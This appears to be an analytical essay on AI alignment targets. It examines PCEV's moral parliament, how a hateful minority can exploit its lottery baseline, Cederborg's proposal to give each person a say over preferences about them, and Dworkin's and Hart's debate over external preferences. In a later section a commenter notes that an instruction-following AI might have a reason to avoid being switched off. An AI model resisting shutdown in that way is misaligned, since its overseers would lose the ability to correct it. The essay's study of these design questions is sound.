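Designers could also give the AI a short list of options. With a list of 100, Bob has only as much influence as five ordinary people, but whoever writes the list has a lot of power. The zero-one rule gives Bob no extra influence, because his favourite is ahead by 1, the same as anyone else's. However, as Sophie's case illustrates, the rule gives someone who sorts all possible worlds into "acceptable" and "forbidden" more say in everyday decisions than someone who sees many shades in between.

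Outside the thought experiment, people might pretend to be like Bob. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about rescaling methods of this kind, found that no non-dictatorial method is immune to lying if it always selects a Pareto outcome, one where nobody can gain without someone else losing. This is a problem for an AI that relies on what people tell it, but not for one that can read everyone's preferences perfectly.

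### The moral parliament

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a different way to give weight to strong feelings. He was writing about a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In his proposal, developed with Toby Ord and still in progress, each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. For example, someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to reducing existential risk, because the utilitarian delegates would give way on other issues in exchange for the donation. Bostrom called the parliament a kind of metaphor and did not think it was exactly right.

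A parliament that simply voted would give all the power to any group with more than half the delegates. To avoid this, Bostrom has the delegates act as if the result were decided by a lottery, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know that.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky added this parliament to his account of CEV so that people who care intensely about one decision could spend most of their influence on it. The delegates in PCEV's parliament represent billions of people rather than the theories one person is considering.

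Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, later wrote up the original version for moral theories. They illustrate it with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her hundred delegates count only human welfare and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty also count the welfare of pigs but not of clams, ten count all animals, and twenty forbid pork. Only the ten who count all animals think the curry is the only acceptable meal, but none of the others strongly object to it. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, because everyone wants to remove any chance of a result they would hate.

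The same incentive protects Cederborg's 49%. Suppose that each member of the majority gains 0.01 from persecuting the minority, and that without a deal the minority would vote for something that leaves each member of the majority 10 worse off. Each member of the majority then expects 0.51 × 0.01 − 0.49 × 10, or about −4.9. A deal to leave everyone in peace is worth 0, so the majority gives up the persecution.

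### How the lottery rewards threats

Under the random-dictator baseline, one randomly drawn participant decides everything if talks fail. Newberry and Ord don't like the name "Random Dictator" for their own lottery, because their delegates bargain before they vote and may all vote for a compromise. But every delegate still judges a compromise against what would happen without one. Cederborg noticed that this comparison gives extra power to people whose favourite outcome is terrible for everyone else.

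In his 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky explains the problem with a simple example. Suppose that 99% of people want an outcome worth +1 to each of them, and that getting nothing is worth 0. The other 1% genuinely want to create Hell for everybody but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as the good outcome is good. If talks fail, the 99% expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

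In Yudkowsky's words, the 1% "can steal the entire future", because the others would be better off with nothing and so would rather hand over everything than take the chance.

More generally, suppose a share q of the population wants an outcome that is H times as bad for the others as the good outcome is good. The others' baseline is then 1 − q(1 + H). If the future's value to the others falls in proportion to the share they give away, the hostile group can demand up to q(1 + H) of the future. For a group of 1% of the population, this works out as follows:

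| Harm the group wants to inflict (H) | What the others expect if talks fail | The most the group can demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the others simply get nothing) | 0.99 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 100 | −0.01 | Everything |

A group that only wants the future for itself can demand a share no larger than its share of the population. Cederborg's point is that more hateful people get more power over PCEV, because the more harm a group wants to do to others, the more it can demand.

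The most they can demand isn't necessarily what they would get. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, analyse the moral parliament with bargaining theory. A standard solution from that theory, due to John Nash, picks the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the baseline. Take one fanatic and 99 other people, and suppose the fanatic would be equally happy with Hell for the others or with the whole future for himself. If he receives a share x of the future, the product is

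(1.01 − x)⁹⁹ × (x − 0.01)

which is largest when x is 0.02. So he gets 2%, twice his share of the population but far from everything. On this solution he would get the whole future only if Hell were 9,900 times as bad as the good outcome is good. Harm still buys power, but at a much lower rate than in Yudkowsky's example.

Fanatics may not want resources at all. In Cederborg's 2023 version of the argument, they believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. They will give up a small chance of the maximum punishment in exchange for the certainty of a lesser one, and the heretics' delegates accept because the small chance is worse. If the maximum punishment is 10,000 times as bad as the good outcome is good, the heretics' baseline is 0.99 − 100, or about −99. Their delegates would then accept the certainty of an outcome almost as bad as the Hell in Yudkowsky's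 example. There is no limit to how horrible the lesser punishment can be, provided the AI can think of something far worse.

The delegates make these concessions because they falsely believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, which would give the fanatics' proposal a chance of winning. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so a proposal from 1% of the population would lose to any proposal that the others could unite behind.

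Newberry and Ord claim that their parliament resists fanaticism, and it does resist the kind they have in mind, where a very improbable theory treats every decision as enormously important. Such a theory would dominate a simple weighted sum, but in the parliament it gets no extra delegates for assigning higher stakes. Cederborg's fanatics gain power because of how much *other* delegates care about avoiding what the fanatics want.

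This difference also helps explain why a procedure that is sensible for moral theories could be dangerous when applied to people. A theory could in principle demand that a person make some rival theory suffer, and would then dominate the parliament in that person's head. Cederborg thinks it would be very surprising if an ordinary person took such a theory seriously. But among billions of people, some certainly want to hurt others.

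Yudkowsky conceded in the same Arbital note that the problem was "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, which he thought ordinary humans probably shouldn't attempt anyway. He did not name another starting point. His concession covers only this way of negotiating, so he could consistently hold that CEV with a different procedure would be safe.

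### Can the parliament be repaired?

A commenter on Cederborg's 2023 post objected that the argument was a type of Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger promises you a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over your wallet. The usual reply is that human utilities have a limit. If they do, the commenter argued, the maximum punishment can't be much worse than a lesser one that is already horrific, so the heretics have no reason to accept the lesser one.

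Cederborg replied that a chance of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is too large to count as Pascal's mugging. He also thought that a clever AI could always find something much worse than the lesser punishment. The commenter is right that a limit would help, but it would have to be tight. If nothing can be more than 50 times as bad as the best outcome is good, 1% of the population can still demand 51% of the future. If nothing can be worse than the best outcome is good, they can demand only 2%. But someone whose utilities were limited that tightly would prefer a 51% chance of paradise and a 49% chance of Hell to nothing happening, and most people would surely refuse that gamble.

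Perhaps people who want to torture everyone else are much rarer than 1%. If there were only one in a million, or 8,000 worldwide, Hell would have to be about a million times as bad as the good outcome is good before they could demand everything. With Hell 100 times as bad, they could demand about a hundredth of a percent of the future, which is small but 101 times their share of the population.

Cederborg doesn't think such people are rare. He points to the common belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell. But many who believe this think the punishment is up to God, and they might be horrified if an AI tried to inflict it. Nobody knows how many would want an AI to do so.

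Extrapolation might also remove the hatred before the parliament meets. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. In another example, someone believes they want to ban green shoes out of kindness. If they could see a printout of their own emotions, they would notice their bitterness towards people who wear them and drop the idea.

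These examples work because the person's hostility depends on a mistake about the world or about themselves. Cederborg's fanatics have made no such mistake by their own standards, since punishing heretics is central to their morality. Learning more can even make a person more hostile. Cederborg imagines an animal rights activist, Jeff, who assumes that everyone would want to protect animals if they knew the facts. When Jeff learns that many fully informed people would still eat meat, he decides that they are bad people and that the AI should punish them.

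Extrapolation would also have to change the minds of nearly all the fanatics. If 1% of people start out as fanatics and Hell is 100 times as bad as the good outcome is good, it would have to change about 98 in every 100 of them just to bring what fanatics can demand below 2% of the future. Whether real people's hatred would survive reflection is an open question that a thought experiment can't settle.

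The designers could leave the fanatics out. The AI in these examples can see exactly what everyone wants, so it could identify them. But somebody would have to decide how much ill will is too much, such as whether a man who wants his ex-wife to be a little unhappy counts as a fanatic. Exclusion would also undermine one of the main attractions of CEV, which Yudkowsky presents as a goal that people with very different values can agree on before they know the result. The excluded people would also lose their protection, because their wishes about their own lives would no longer count and the remaining delegates could agree to do anything to them. Cederborg instead proposes keeping the fanatics in the parliament but ignoring their hostile wishes about people who don't approve. A separate proposal would restrict the talks to Pareto improvements.

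The most direct fix is to drop the lottery and have the delegates bargain knowing that the option with the most votes wins. A hateful 1% then has nothing it can use as a threat. But a united 51% no longer has any reason to compromise and can do whatever it likes to everyone else. The vegans from Arbital's example would also lose their bargaining power, and would have to hope that the majority didn't care much about eating animals.

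A designer could compromise, for instance by having the delegates assume a lottery among only the options that get at least 5% of the vote. A hateful 1% would then have no leverage, and a narrow majority would still have to negotiate with the other 49%. But a hateful 6% could demand everything if Hell were 100 times as bad as the good outcome is good, and a peaceful 4% would have nothing to bargain with.

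## The case for giving each person a say over preferences about them

Each way of repairing PCEV's parliament leaves someone exposed to either a few hateful people or a united majority. Cederborg thinks designers should give each person a say in which preferences about that person the AI adopts, a feature he calls SPADI, instead of looking for a better way to work out what everyone wants collectively.

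### What the criterion asks for

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* sets the condition that each person has meaningful influence over the adoption of those preferences that refer to her. "Each person" rules out a design that protects only the citizens of one country or the designers' friends. "Adoption" means that a person gets a say in what goes into the AI's goals, which is much less than a say in everything the AI does. Deciding which preferences "refer to" someone takes some work, since a wish about all trumpet players is also a wish about each individual trumpet player.

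The word "meaningful" is vague. One vote in 8 billion clearly isn't meaningful influence, and a veto clearly is. Suppose Dave gets a million votes on questions about himself and everyone else gets one. If the others voted by flipping coins, one side would almost never lead by more than 400,000 votes, so Dave would decide nearly every question. If they all voted against him, he would lose by 8,000 to one. Whether a million votes give him meaningful influence depends on which of these cases we have in mind.

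Cederborg accepts this vagueness because he considers SPADI necessary for a safe alignment target but far from sufficient. *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* illustrates the idea with a man called Gregg, who counts most people as heretics and believes that any AI has a duty to hurt heretics as much as possible. Gregg sincerely rejects every AI that neglects this duty. He would therefore reject any good AI, and designers should drop a plan that clearly delights him. His disapproval doesn't show that a plan is good, since he would also reject an AI that tortured everyone, including the faithful. An unclear reaction from him matters little, because the designers treat it like a clear rejection and keep looking for other faults.

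SPADI is supposed to work in the same way. Cederborg compares his research to showing that one spot contains a landmine, which is much easier than showing that a whole path is safe. However, a criterion that rules out only clear failures is easy to satisfy in form alone. A project could have an AI delegate interview each person about the preferences that concern them and promise to take the answers into account. It would be hard to say that this project clearly lacks SPADI, even if the interviews rarely changed anything.

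### Why Steve might need a say

The argument that SPADI is necessary is about Steve, who has no special influence over the AI project. The project's sovereign AI takes its whole goal from billions of people and follows the same rules for each of them. The argument runs as follows:

1. A capable AI that wants to hurt Steve will find a way to do it.
2. The AI's wishes for Steve depend on which preferences about him it adopts.
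3. If Steve has no meaningful influence over this adoption, he has no reason to expect that the AI will want to help him rather than hurt him.
4. So Steve should oppose any such AI that lacks SPADI.

Cederborg supports the claim about capable AIs by comparing Steve's protection to a box that has to hold a very clever AI. The designers could block every attack a human can think of and still miss one that the AI finds. This holds whether or not Steve is selfish, because the AI can target whatever or whomever he cares about.

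This is plausible if the AI wants, all things considered, to hurt Steve. But an AI can adopt a hostile wish without wanting to hurt him overall. If its goal gives a small weight to Steve's suffering and a larger weight to his happiness, greater intelligence makes it better at making him happy. The danger depends on the balance of the preferences it adopts, so one hostile wish among billions need not frighten him.

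Steve's fate depends only partly on the preferences the AI adopts about him. An AI with no wishes about Steve could still ruin his life by covering his town with solar panels. Cederborg accepts this, which is one reason he calls SPADI insufficient, and he leaves the problem of AIs that miss their target to other researchers. A sovereign AI might also go on learning what people want for decades, and a say at the launch would do little for Steve if the AI adopted new preferences about him twenty years later.

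### Can Steve count on goodwill?

A group's wishes need not be kind to its members. Cederborg argues that Steve can't expect goodwill because the population includes many unusual and hostile people, and some aggregation rules give them a great deal of power.

Still, people often have good reason to expect goodwill that they can't influence. A newborn has no say in what its parents want for it, but most parents want their children to thrive. Someone who faints in the street can usually expect a stranger to help. If an AI gets its goals from people, people's ordinary feelings about strangers are evidence of how the AI will treat Steve.

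Suppose that 99% of people wish Steve well, but only with a strength of 0.01, while the other 1% want to hurt him and feel this fifty times as strongly. Among 8 billion people, the goodwill adds up to about 79 million and the ill will to 40 million, so an AI that maximises the sum will help Steve. With that rule, the hostile 1% win only if their hatred is more than 99 times as strong as the others' goodwill. Under majority rule, they lose however strongly they feel. Under PCEV's lottery, they could use a threat of Hell to gain power over the outcome. Steve's prospects therefore depend on the aggregation rule and on what people are like, so "no reason" is too strong.

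Cederborg could make the weaker claim that Steve's reasons for optimism aren't good enough, given what he stands to lose. Suppose there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the AI gives Steve a life worth +1, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it gives him one worth −2,000. The expected value is 0.999 − 2, or about −1, which is worse than not existing. Cederborg does claim that a successful project of this kind would, in expectation, be worse for an individual than extinction.

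But nobody knows the real numbers, and an AI with SPADI also carries some risk. If giving Steve a say cut the chance of disaster to 1 in 10,000, his expectation would rise to about +0.8, but if the chance fell only to 1 in 1,500, it would still be about −0.3. The necessity argument doesn't include an estimate of how much safer SPADI makes him.

One reader of Cederborg's 2023 post guessed that nobody would still demand eternal torture after enough reflection. Cederborg replied that Steve would need SPADI even in a population without hatred, because a design can go wrong in ways nobody foresaw. PCEV's flaw, for example, went unnoticed for years. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to any new design that includes SPADI.

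A better reason to want a say may be that goodwill can also do damage. Anna's mother loves her and wants her to become a lawyer. The billions of people who want to change Dave may sincerely believe he'd be better off if he changed. Steve can expect the AI to pursue what other people consider good for him and still dread what it will do.

Designers could try to protect Dave without giving him a say, by having the AI ignore every wish to hurt someone. He would then have some reason to expect goodwill despite having no influence. Cederborg's own consent filter relies partly on the same idea, since it lets through concern for a person's well-being without requiring that person's consent. But the designers would have to define hurting, and if they defined it carelessly, the AI might treat the wish to change Dave as kindness. Dave would notice the mistake immediately, but without a say he could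 do nothing about it.

### Why no Group AI can have SPADI

Cederborg also argues that no Group AI can have SPADI. His proof uses the case of Dave and his knuckles, in which any AI must either change Dave or leave him alone. An AI that leaves him alone isn't doing what the group wants, so it isn't a Group AI. An AI that changes him has adopted a preference about Dave that he opposes, and for no further purpose, so it lacks SPADI.

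One case is enough for the proof because both labels describe a whole design, not its behaviour on one occasion. If everyone on earth cared only about cheesecake, a Group AI and an AI built to maximise cheesecake would both produce as much cheesecake as possible. They would still be different designs, because they would behave differently if people started to want something else.

However, the proof works only if SPADI gives Dave something close to a veto. Cederborg says that if the AI changes Dave, it has adopted a preference in a way that Dave had "no control over". But SPADI requires only meaningful influence, and a person can have that and still be outvoted. Suppose everyone gets a million votes on questions about themselves. Dave still loses the vote about his knuckles by a huge margin, but he would win almost any vote about himself on which other people were evenly divided. If this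 counts as meaningful influence, the AI has SPADI and still does what the group wants with Dave.

Cederborg could reply that influence isn't worth much if it fails when everyone is against you, since that is when you need it most. This is a good argument for a veto, but the argument about Steve showed at most that he needs enough influence to have some reason to expect goodwill.

The claim that every Group AI changes Dave also depends on how we define a group's will. A jury that must be unanimous hasn't decided anything while one juror holds out. If humanity also had to be unanimous, the group would have no will about Dave, and an AI that followed this rule would leave him alone. Cederborg excludes this case by stipulating that everyone agrees on what the group's will is. A unanimity rule would also be of little use, because 8 billion people would almost never all agree.

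So the result follows mostly from the definitions. It resembles a proof that no club can both always follow the majority and always let a single member refuse. The result is still useful to designers because it shows that they would have to give Dave a veto deliberately, since a cleverer voting rule or a more careful extrapolation won't produce one as a side effect.

The proof doesn't show that they'd have to give up much else. A designer could keep all of CEV and add a veto over preferences about oneself, although Cederborg would no longer call the result a Group AI. In an online discussion with him, a defender of CEV made a similar suggestion, that the volition of humanity might include boundaries within which each person's own values count for more. Cederborg replied that if "something like CEV" could include PCEV with his consent rule added, it might possibly be a good long-term solution,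 so their remaining disagreement was partly about what to call the design.

### When the group itself values autonomy

Nobody in Dave's case cares about individual autonomy, but most real people do to some degree. Suppose each of the other 8 billion people has a preference of strength 1 for Dave to change, and a preference of strength 2 for everyone to be free to keep their own character. A Group AI that adds up these preferences will leave him alone.

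Dave then keeps his character only as long as other people value his freedom to keep it, and he has no influence over whether they do. They may also make exceptions, since many people value freedom in general but would happily change the character of someone they consider dangerous or disgusting.

The group could go further and have the AI give everyone a permanent veto over preferences about themselves. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that humanity could move from a collective starting point to an individual one. Many countries' bills of rights arose similarly, when one majority agreed to limit what later majorities could do. Once everyone had this veto, Dave's protection would no longer depend on other people's feelings. But he would have no meaningful say in whether the group took this step, and others may be least willing to give a veto to the people who need it most.

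### Whether a group wants anything before someone picks a rule

Cederborg argues that "humanity" can't object to anything until somebody chooses an aggregation rule. He suspects that Group AIs appeal to people because they imagine that humanity already wants something, and that designers only need to describe it correctly. On that view, if the AI started hurting people, humanity would surely object, which would show that the designers had made a mistake.

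For example, among the nine friends choosing a restaurant, Thai had the most first choices, but Italian beat every other option one-on-one. If the two friends who put Italian first prefer burgers to Thai, burgers beat Thai five to four in a run-off between the two options with the most first choices. So which of the three the group wants depends on the voting rule, even though none of the friends has changed their mind. They could vote on which rule to use, but they would need a rule for counting that vote.

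Cederborg argues that extrapolating a single person is different because the person exists before the designers start work. Anna can look at the AI's model of her wishes and say that it's wrong. The designers can even start with an extrapolation that changes nothing, which gives them Anna as she is. They have no such starting point for billions of people who disagree about how to settle disagreements.

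The contrast isn't quite as sharp as Cederborg makes it. Anna may want to practise the cello and also want to stay in bed, and some method has to settle conflicts like this before she has one coherent set of wishes. For this reason, one of his readers doubts that most individuals have an extrapolated volition of their own. Groups also sometimes want things regardless of the rule used to combine their members' wishes. If all nine friends hate the fish restaurant, no sensible rule would pick it. Cederborg relies on this himself when he says that every Group AI would change Dave, a claim he can make only because every reasonable rule gives the same answer.

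Where the rules disagree, though, intelligence doesn't help anyone find the right one. Some designers might leave the choice to a wiser, extrapolated version of a person Cederborg calls Tim. Cederborg points out that extrapolated Tim could pick PCEV without making a technical mistake, because PCEV is a valid way of combining people's wishes. The designers could instead ask Tim for a rule that treats individuals well. They would then be relying on his kindness as well as his intelligence, and Steve might prefer a protection that doesn't depend on Tim.

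A commenter on the 2025 post agrees that combining many people's values requires choices about values. The commenter argues that whoever makes those choices is aligning the AI to their own idea of what is good, so the supposed society is "just a society of you". Unlike the post, the commenter concludes that designers should build AIs that follow instructions.

### A person and their cells

Cederborg uses the example of a person's cells to question the assumption that what is good for a group must be good for its members. Suppose a man wants to upload his mind to a computer and would prefer that his cells didn't survive the procedure. An AI that does what he wants will kill them all. Nobody would conclude that the AI had misunderstood him, because a man and a cell are different kinds of things, and what he wants can be bad for his cells. Their interests often coincide, as when he puts on a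 seatbelt, but there is no reason to expect that they always will.

The analogy shows that a group's will can be terrible for its members, but it is much weaker evidence about how often this will happen. The man's cells have no wishes for the AI to consult when it works out what he wants. A group's will comes from its members' wishes, and most rules for combining those wishes make the group favour an outcome more as more members favour it. Under majority rule, a group can't choose to kill all its members unless most of them vote for it, whereas the man can decide to destroy all his cells although none of them wants it. A single member has much more to fear, because the others can outvote him.

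When Cederborg used the analogy in an online discussion, another participant rejected even the part about cells. This person would never accept a future that lost the information in their cells, and thought that people make up a group much as cells make up a person. Cederborg admitted he had been wrong about how this participant felt. He still maintained that we have to look at the facts about a particular person to find out whether an AI that did what they wanted would leave any of their cells alive.

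### The same say for everyone

Under SPADI, everyone has the same say over preferences about themselves, so Dave's veto isn't a special privilege, even though it lets him overrule 8 billion people. Cederborg emphasises that designers can give everyone this say without contradiction, which they couldn't do with control over outcomes, as the monument example showed.

An equal rule can still burden some people more than others, as a law against theft burdens thieves more than anyone else. Gregg would lose what matters most to him, and he rejects this kind of protection as immoral. Cederborg says that Group AIs are bad for individuals, and that all his readers are individuals. He doesn't claim that SPADI is objectively right or that a Group AI is objectively bad.

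He finds it strange that designers who care about Steve would leave SPADI out. They would be giving an AI an enormous ability to hurt Steve, with no restrictions on what it may do to him, while denying him any say in its preferences about him. Yudkowsky's old worry about writing down rights suggests one reason to leave it out. SPADI is a right that the designers would have to define before anyone knew how it would work in practice, and a mistake might be very hard to correct.

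### Will anyone build such an AI?

Several critics think this debate is about AIs that nobody will build, or that nobody should. Seth Herd, the commenter who expects the first really capable systems to follow instructions, agrees that people should analyse alignment targets before using them. But he would start with instruction-following, since developers may be reluctant to change course if someone finds a flaw late. He already sees a possible flaw in it, because an AI that puts new instructions ahead of old ones has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't receive instructions afterwards.

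Others would rule out sovereign AI altogether. A commenter on Cederborg's post about protective boundaries would like a democratic world government to use powerful AI tools to stop anyone from building a superintelligence while alignment research continues. This commenter doesn't think trying to satisfy everyone's preferences makes sense, and would settle for a minimal government that most people could live with. A critic commenting on *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* imagines an international coalition whose members inspect each other, and guesses that it might hold back AI progress for about ten years. This critic would combine the coalition with corrigible AIs, which let people correct them or switch them off.

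Cederborg replies that it doesn't matter much whether anyone should build a sovereign AI if someone eventually might. An obedient AI may be only a stage on the way to a sovereign one, and the people who control it might be in a hurry. In his example, the UN Security Council controls the obedient AI and has agreed on a sovereign AI to build, but wants more time to check the plan. A new political movement is about to take power in one of the five countries with a veto. If the council waits, it may lose its chance for good, so its members may launch the sovereign AI before the plan has been checked.

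*The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, which Cederborg wrote with Chi Nguyen, adds that success with a limited AI could make people overconfident. If a method for keeping that AI corrigible worked well, its designers might assume it would also work on a sovereign AI, and take a chance on a doubtful alignment target, believing they could fix it later. Nguyen, who mostly helped make the case clearer, says she hasn't thought deeply about many of its points and disagrees with some of the details.

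Cederborg thinks there is a problem with relying on obedient AIs to help people choose a good target. If the AI already has a definition of what humanity wants, then somebody has chosen an aggregation rule, perhaps by accident. If it has no such definition, it can't tell when it is leading its users towards a disastrous one. An accidental choice is plausible because developers already train their AIs to comply with certain moral ideas as well as to be helpful.

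The dilemma leaves out a more modest kind of help. PCEV's flaw is in its bargaining arithmetic, and an AI could work out who gains power under a proposed rule without having any view about what humanity wants. Its users could then decide whether they minded. Cederborg accepts that assistants might help, perhaps a great deal, and objects only to counting on it. Herd agrees that it would be unsafe to assume an obedient AI could solve the problem for its successors, but he thinks researchers should look for the best plan that developers might actually adopt, even if it isn't safe.

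The remaining dispute is largely about priorities. Cederborg says that nobody works full-time on analysing targets for sovereign AIs, and that a little work could prevent an outcome much worse than extinction. One critic suspects that people do work on it but keep quiet because it is unpopular to admit to aiming for a sovereign AI. The critic would be glad to see new people take up the subject but isn't convinced that current safety researchers should switch to it.

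If the critics are right and the most powerful AIs simply follow instructions, those AIs will treat Dave however their controllers want. He still has no more influence over the controllers' wishes than over those of 8 billion strangers, unless a law or an election gives him some.

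## Which preferences are about a particular person

To give Dave a veto over preferences about himself, the AI has to know which preferences those are. Cederborg's rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* applies whenever "a preference is about Steve", and he relies on common sense to interpret "about". He thinks any reading that isn't very convoluted would stop the fanatics in PCEV's parliament. That is probably true, but the AI would also have to classify billions of less extreme preferences.

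### A formal test

We can write a possible world as a list:

x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, z)

Here x₁ covers the first person's own circumstances, such as her health, character and job, x₂ covers the second person's, and so on. Everything else, from the weather to the moon, goes into z. Person j has a preference about person i if there are two worlds, x and x′, that differ only in i's circumstances and

uⱼ(x) ≠ uⱼ(x′)

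This works for Dave. Changing only his character raises 8 billion people's utilities, so they all have a preference about him.

The test also separates ends from means. Suppose Karl wants Lena to fail an entrance exam only because he would then get her place. If we hold Karl's admission fixed, he doesn't care how Lena does, so his wish isn't about her. An AI that adopts his wish to get in could still sabotage her exam to get him admitted.

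Whether the AI counts a preference as being about a particular person depends on which worlds it compares. Checking every possible world is a lot of work, so the AI might start from the actual world and change one person's circumstances at a time. This can miss some preferences. For example, a fanatic might be content as long as at least a million heretics suffer, in a world where two million already do. Releasing any one heretic would make no difference to the fanatic, so the AI would conclude that the preference is about nobody, even though it may be the reason all two million are suffering.

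The full test avoids this mistake, because in a world with exactly a million suffering heretics, Steve's release does matter to the fanatic. But it also counts very general wishes as personal. Someone who would like nobody to steal has a preference about every person on earth, since any of them might steal.

### How the answer depends on the description

A more serious problem is that we can get different answers by describing the same worlds differently. Suppose Anna and Ben are neighbours who each have a red or a blue front door, and Ben wants his door to match Anna's. We can list the colour of each door under its owner's circumstances. Then repainting only Anna's door changes Ben's utility, so his preference is about Anna.

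But we could also describe Anna's circumstances by the colour of her door and Ben's by whether his door matches hers. This describes the same four worlds, because "Anna's is red, Ben's doesn't match" means that Ben's door is blue. If we change Anna's circumstances and keep Ben's fixed, both doors change colour and Ben is exactly as happy as before, so on this description his preference is only about himself.

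The test could allow only intrinsic facts, which are facts about a person that don't depend on anyone or anything else. This would keep the second description off Ben's list, because matching is a relation between two doors. But it would also rule out being married, employed, or free to leave the country. Anna would probably want a say over an AI's wish that her husband leave her, and this version of the test wouldn't give her one.

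Even a preference about ordinary noise can be hard to classify. A tenant wants the man upstairs to stop playing the trumpet so that she can sleep. If we count his playing as part of his circumstances and the noise in her bedroom as part of hers, we have to imagine him playing while her bedroom stays quiet. She wouldn't mind that, so her wish is about her own sleep. If we instead count the playing and the noise as a single event in his life, her wish is about him.

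So somebody has to decide which matters belong to which person before the AI can run the test. Amartya Sen's idea of a protected personal sphere, where each person's own preference prevails, depends on the same decision.

### Dworkin's personal and external preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a simpler distinction in his 1977 book *Taking Rights Seriously*. A personal preference is about the goods, advantages or liberties assigned to oneself, and an external preference is about those assigned to other people. BLTC Research's *Preference* draws the distinction more broadly, between what I do or get and what others do or get. Dworkin's narrower wording may not cover a wish to change Dave's character, because his character isn't a good that anyone assigns.

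Dworkin thought a fair count of preferences should leave out the external ones. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments must treat their citizens with equal concern and respect.
2. Adding up preferences can satisfy this duty because everybody counts for one and nobody for more than one.
3. If external preferences are included, how well a person does depends partly on how much other people like or despise her. Dworkin calls this a form of double counting.
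4. A count that treats people as equals therefore has to exclude external preferences.
5. In practice, nobody can reliably separate the two kinds of preference in a majority vote.
6. So where external preferences are likely to tip a vote against some liberty, people need a right to that liberty which the vote can't override.

Dworkin's example is a vote on a swimming pool. Suppose 40 residents want to swim, 45 would rather have a theatre, and 10 would use neither but support the pool because they want the swimmers to have it. The pool wins by 50 to 45. Dworkin objects that the swimmers benefit from other people's votes as well as their own.

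H. L. A. Hart attacked this argument in *Between Utility and Rights*, a 1979 essay reprinted in Nino's *Rights* (1992). Hart says it would be double counting if a Brahmin had two votes and an Untouchable had one. But in the swimming-pool case, each of the 95 residents has one vote. Ignoring the ten who don't swim would be "undercounting", and presumably just as bad.

Both of them have a point, as a formula from Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* helps to show. Russell, a computer scientist, writes Alice's overall happiness as her own well-being plus some multiple of Bob's:

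u(Alice) = w(Alice) + C × w(Bob)

If C is positive, Alice cares about Bob, and if it is negative, she wishes him ill. When an AI adds up everyone's utilities, Bob's well-being has a total weight of 1 plus the sum of everyone else's C towards him. If 8 billion people each care about a famous singer with a C of 0.001, her well-being has about 8 million times the weight of that of a hermit nobody cares about. No preference is counted twice, as Hart insists, but her well-being is counted millions of times, which is what worried Dworkin. If everyone's C towards the hermit is below about −1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, his weight is negative and the AI will try to make him miserable.

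Hart also points out that hostile external preferences are objectionable because they deny someone a liberty. They don't add anyone's support to the victim's opponents the way the ten non-swimmers supported the swimmers. External preferences can also favour liberty. He suggests that the wishes of liberal heterosexuals may have tipped the balance when England legalised homosexual acts in 1967, and excluding every external preference would have excluded those wishes too.

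Hart also denies that losing such a vote means being treated as inferior. The message to the minority may only be "You and your supporters are too few". In a working democracy they can keep arguing and win later, as the English reformers did after several defeats. This is a good reply on Dworkin's own terms, but it does little to help Dave. Once the AI has changed his character, he no longer wants what he lost, so nobody is left to campaign for it.

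Hart would base the protection of important liberties on their value in people's lives rather than on equality. He notes that personal preferences can also threaten these liberties, as when people want to suppress free speech because they think it endangers their prosperity. Dworkin's distinction doesn't exclude such preferences. He excluded a white person's preference for segregated company, which he called parasitic on a prejudice about other people. But he classed a white applicant's wish for a law school to exclude black applicants as personal if the applicant only wanted to improve his own chances, and that wish has the same structure as Karl's wish about Lena.

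Dworkin replied in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), relying less on double counting and more on contradiction. Suppose many people want Sarah's preferences to count twice as much as everyone else's. A system based on counting everyone equally can't satisfy this wish without contradicting that principle. For the same reason, it can't give weight to a Nazi's wish that Jews count for less. Dworkin extended the argument to people who want to restrict others for living in a way they consider ignoble.

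This argument is stronger, but it covers fewer wishes. The ten residents who want the swimmers to have a pool aren't asking anyone to count the swimmers twice. Dave's neighbours might also agree that he counts as much as they do, think no less of him for cracking his knuckles, and still want him to be different. If so, counting their wish doesn't seem to contradict equality.

### Drawing the line by motive

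In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams, the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi excluded preferences with clearly antisocial motives, such as sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite. He still counted people with such preferences as members of the moral community.

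Harsanyi's filter keeps most of the preferences based on kindness that Dworkin's would exclude. Heath (1988) quotes Harsanyi as counting a person's special concern for close associates among their personal preferences, whereas Dworkin would call it external. But Harsanyi's filter helps Dave only if his neighbours dislike him.

Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, raises a similar problem for utilitarians. If they look only at amounts of satisfaction, they can't distinguish a starving person's satisfaction at being fed from his satisfaction at having his sadism indulged. Goodin proposes laundering preferences, which means ignoring the perverse ones before adding up the rest, as well as using rights to block bad results afterwards. He argues that this needn't be disrespectful, because people have some preferences they wish they didn't have and others they would be ashamed to defend in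 public.

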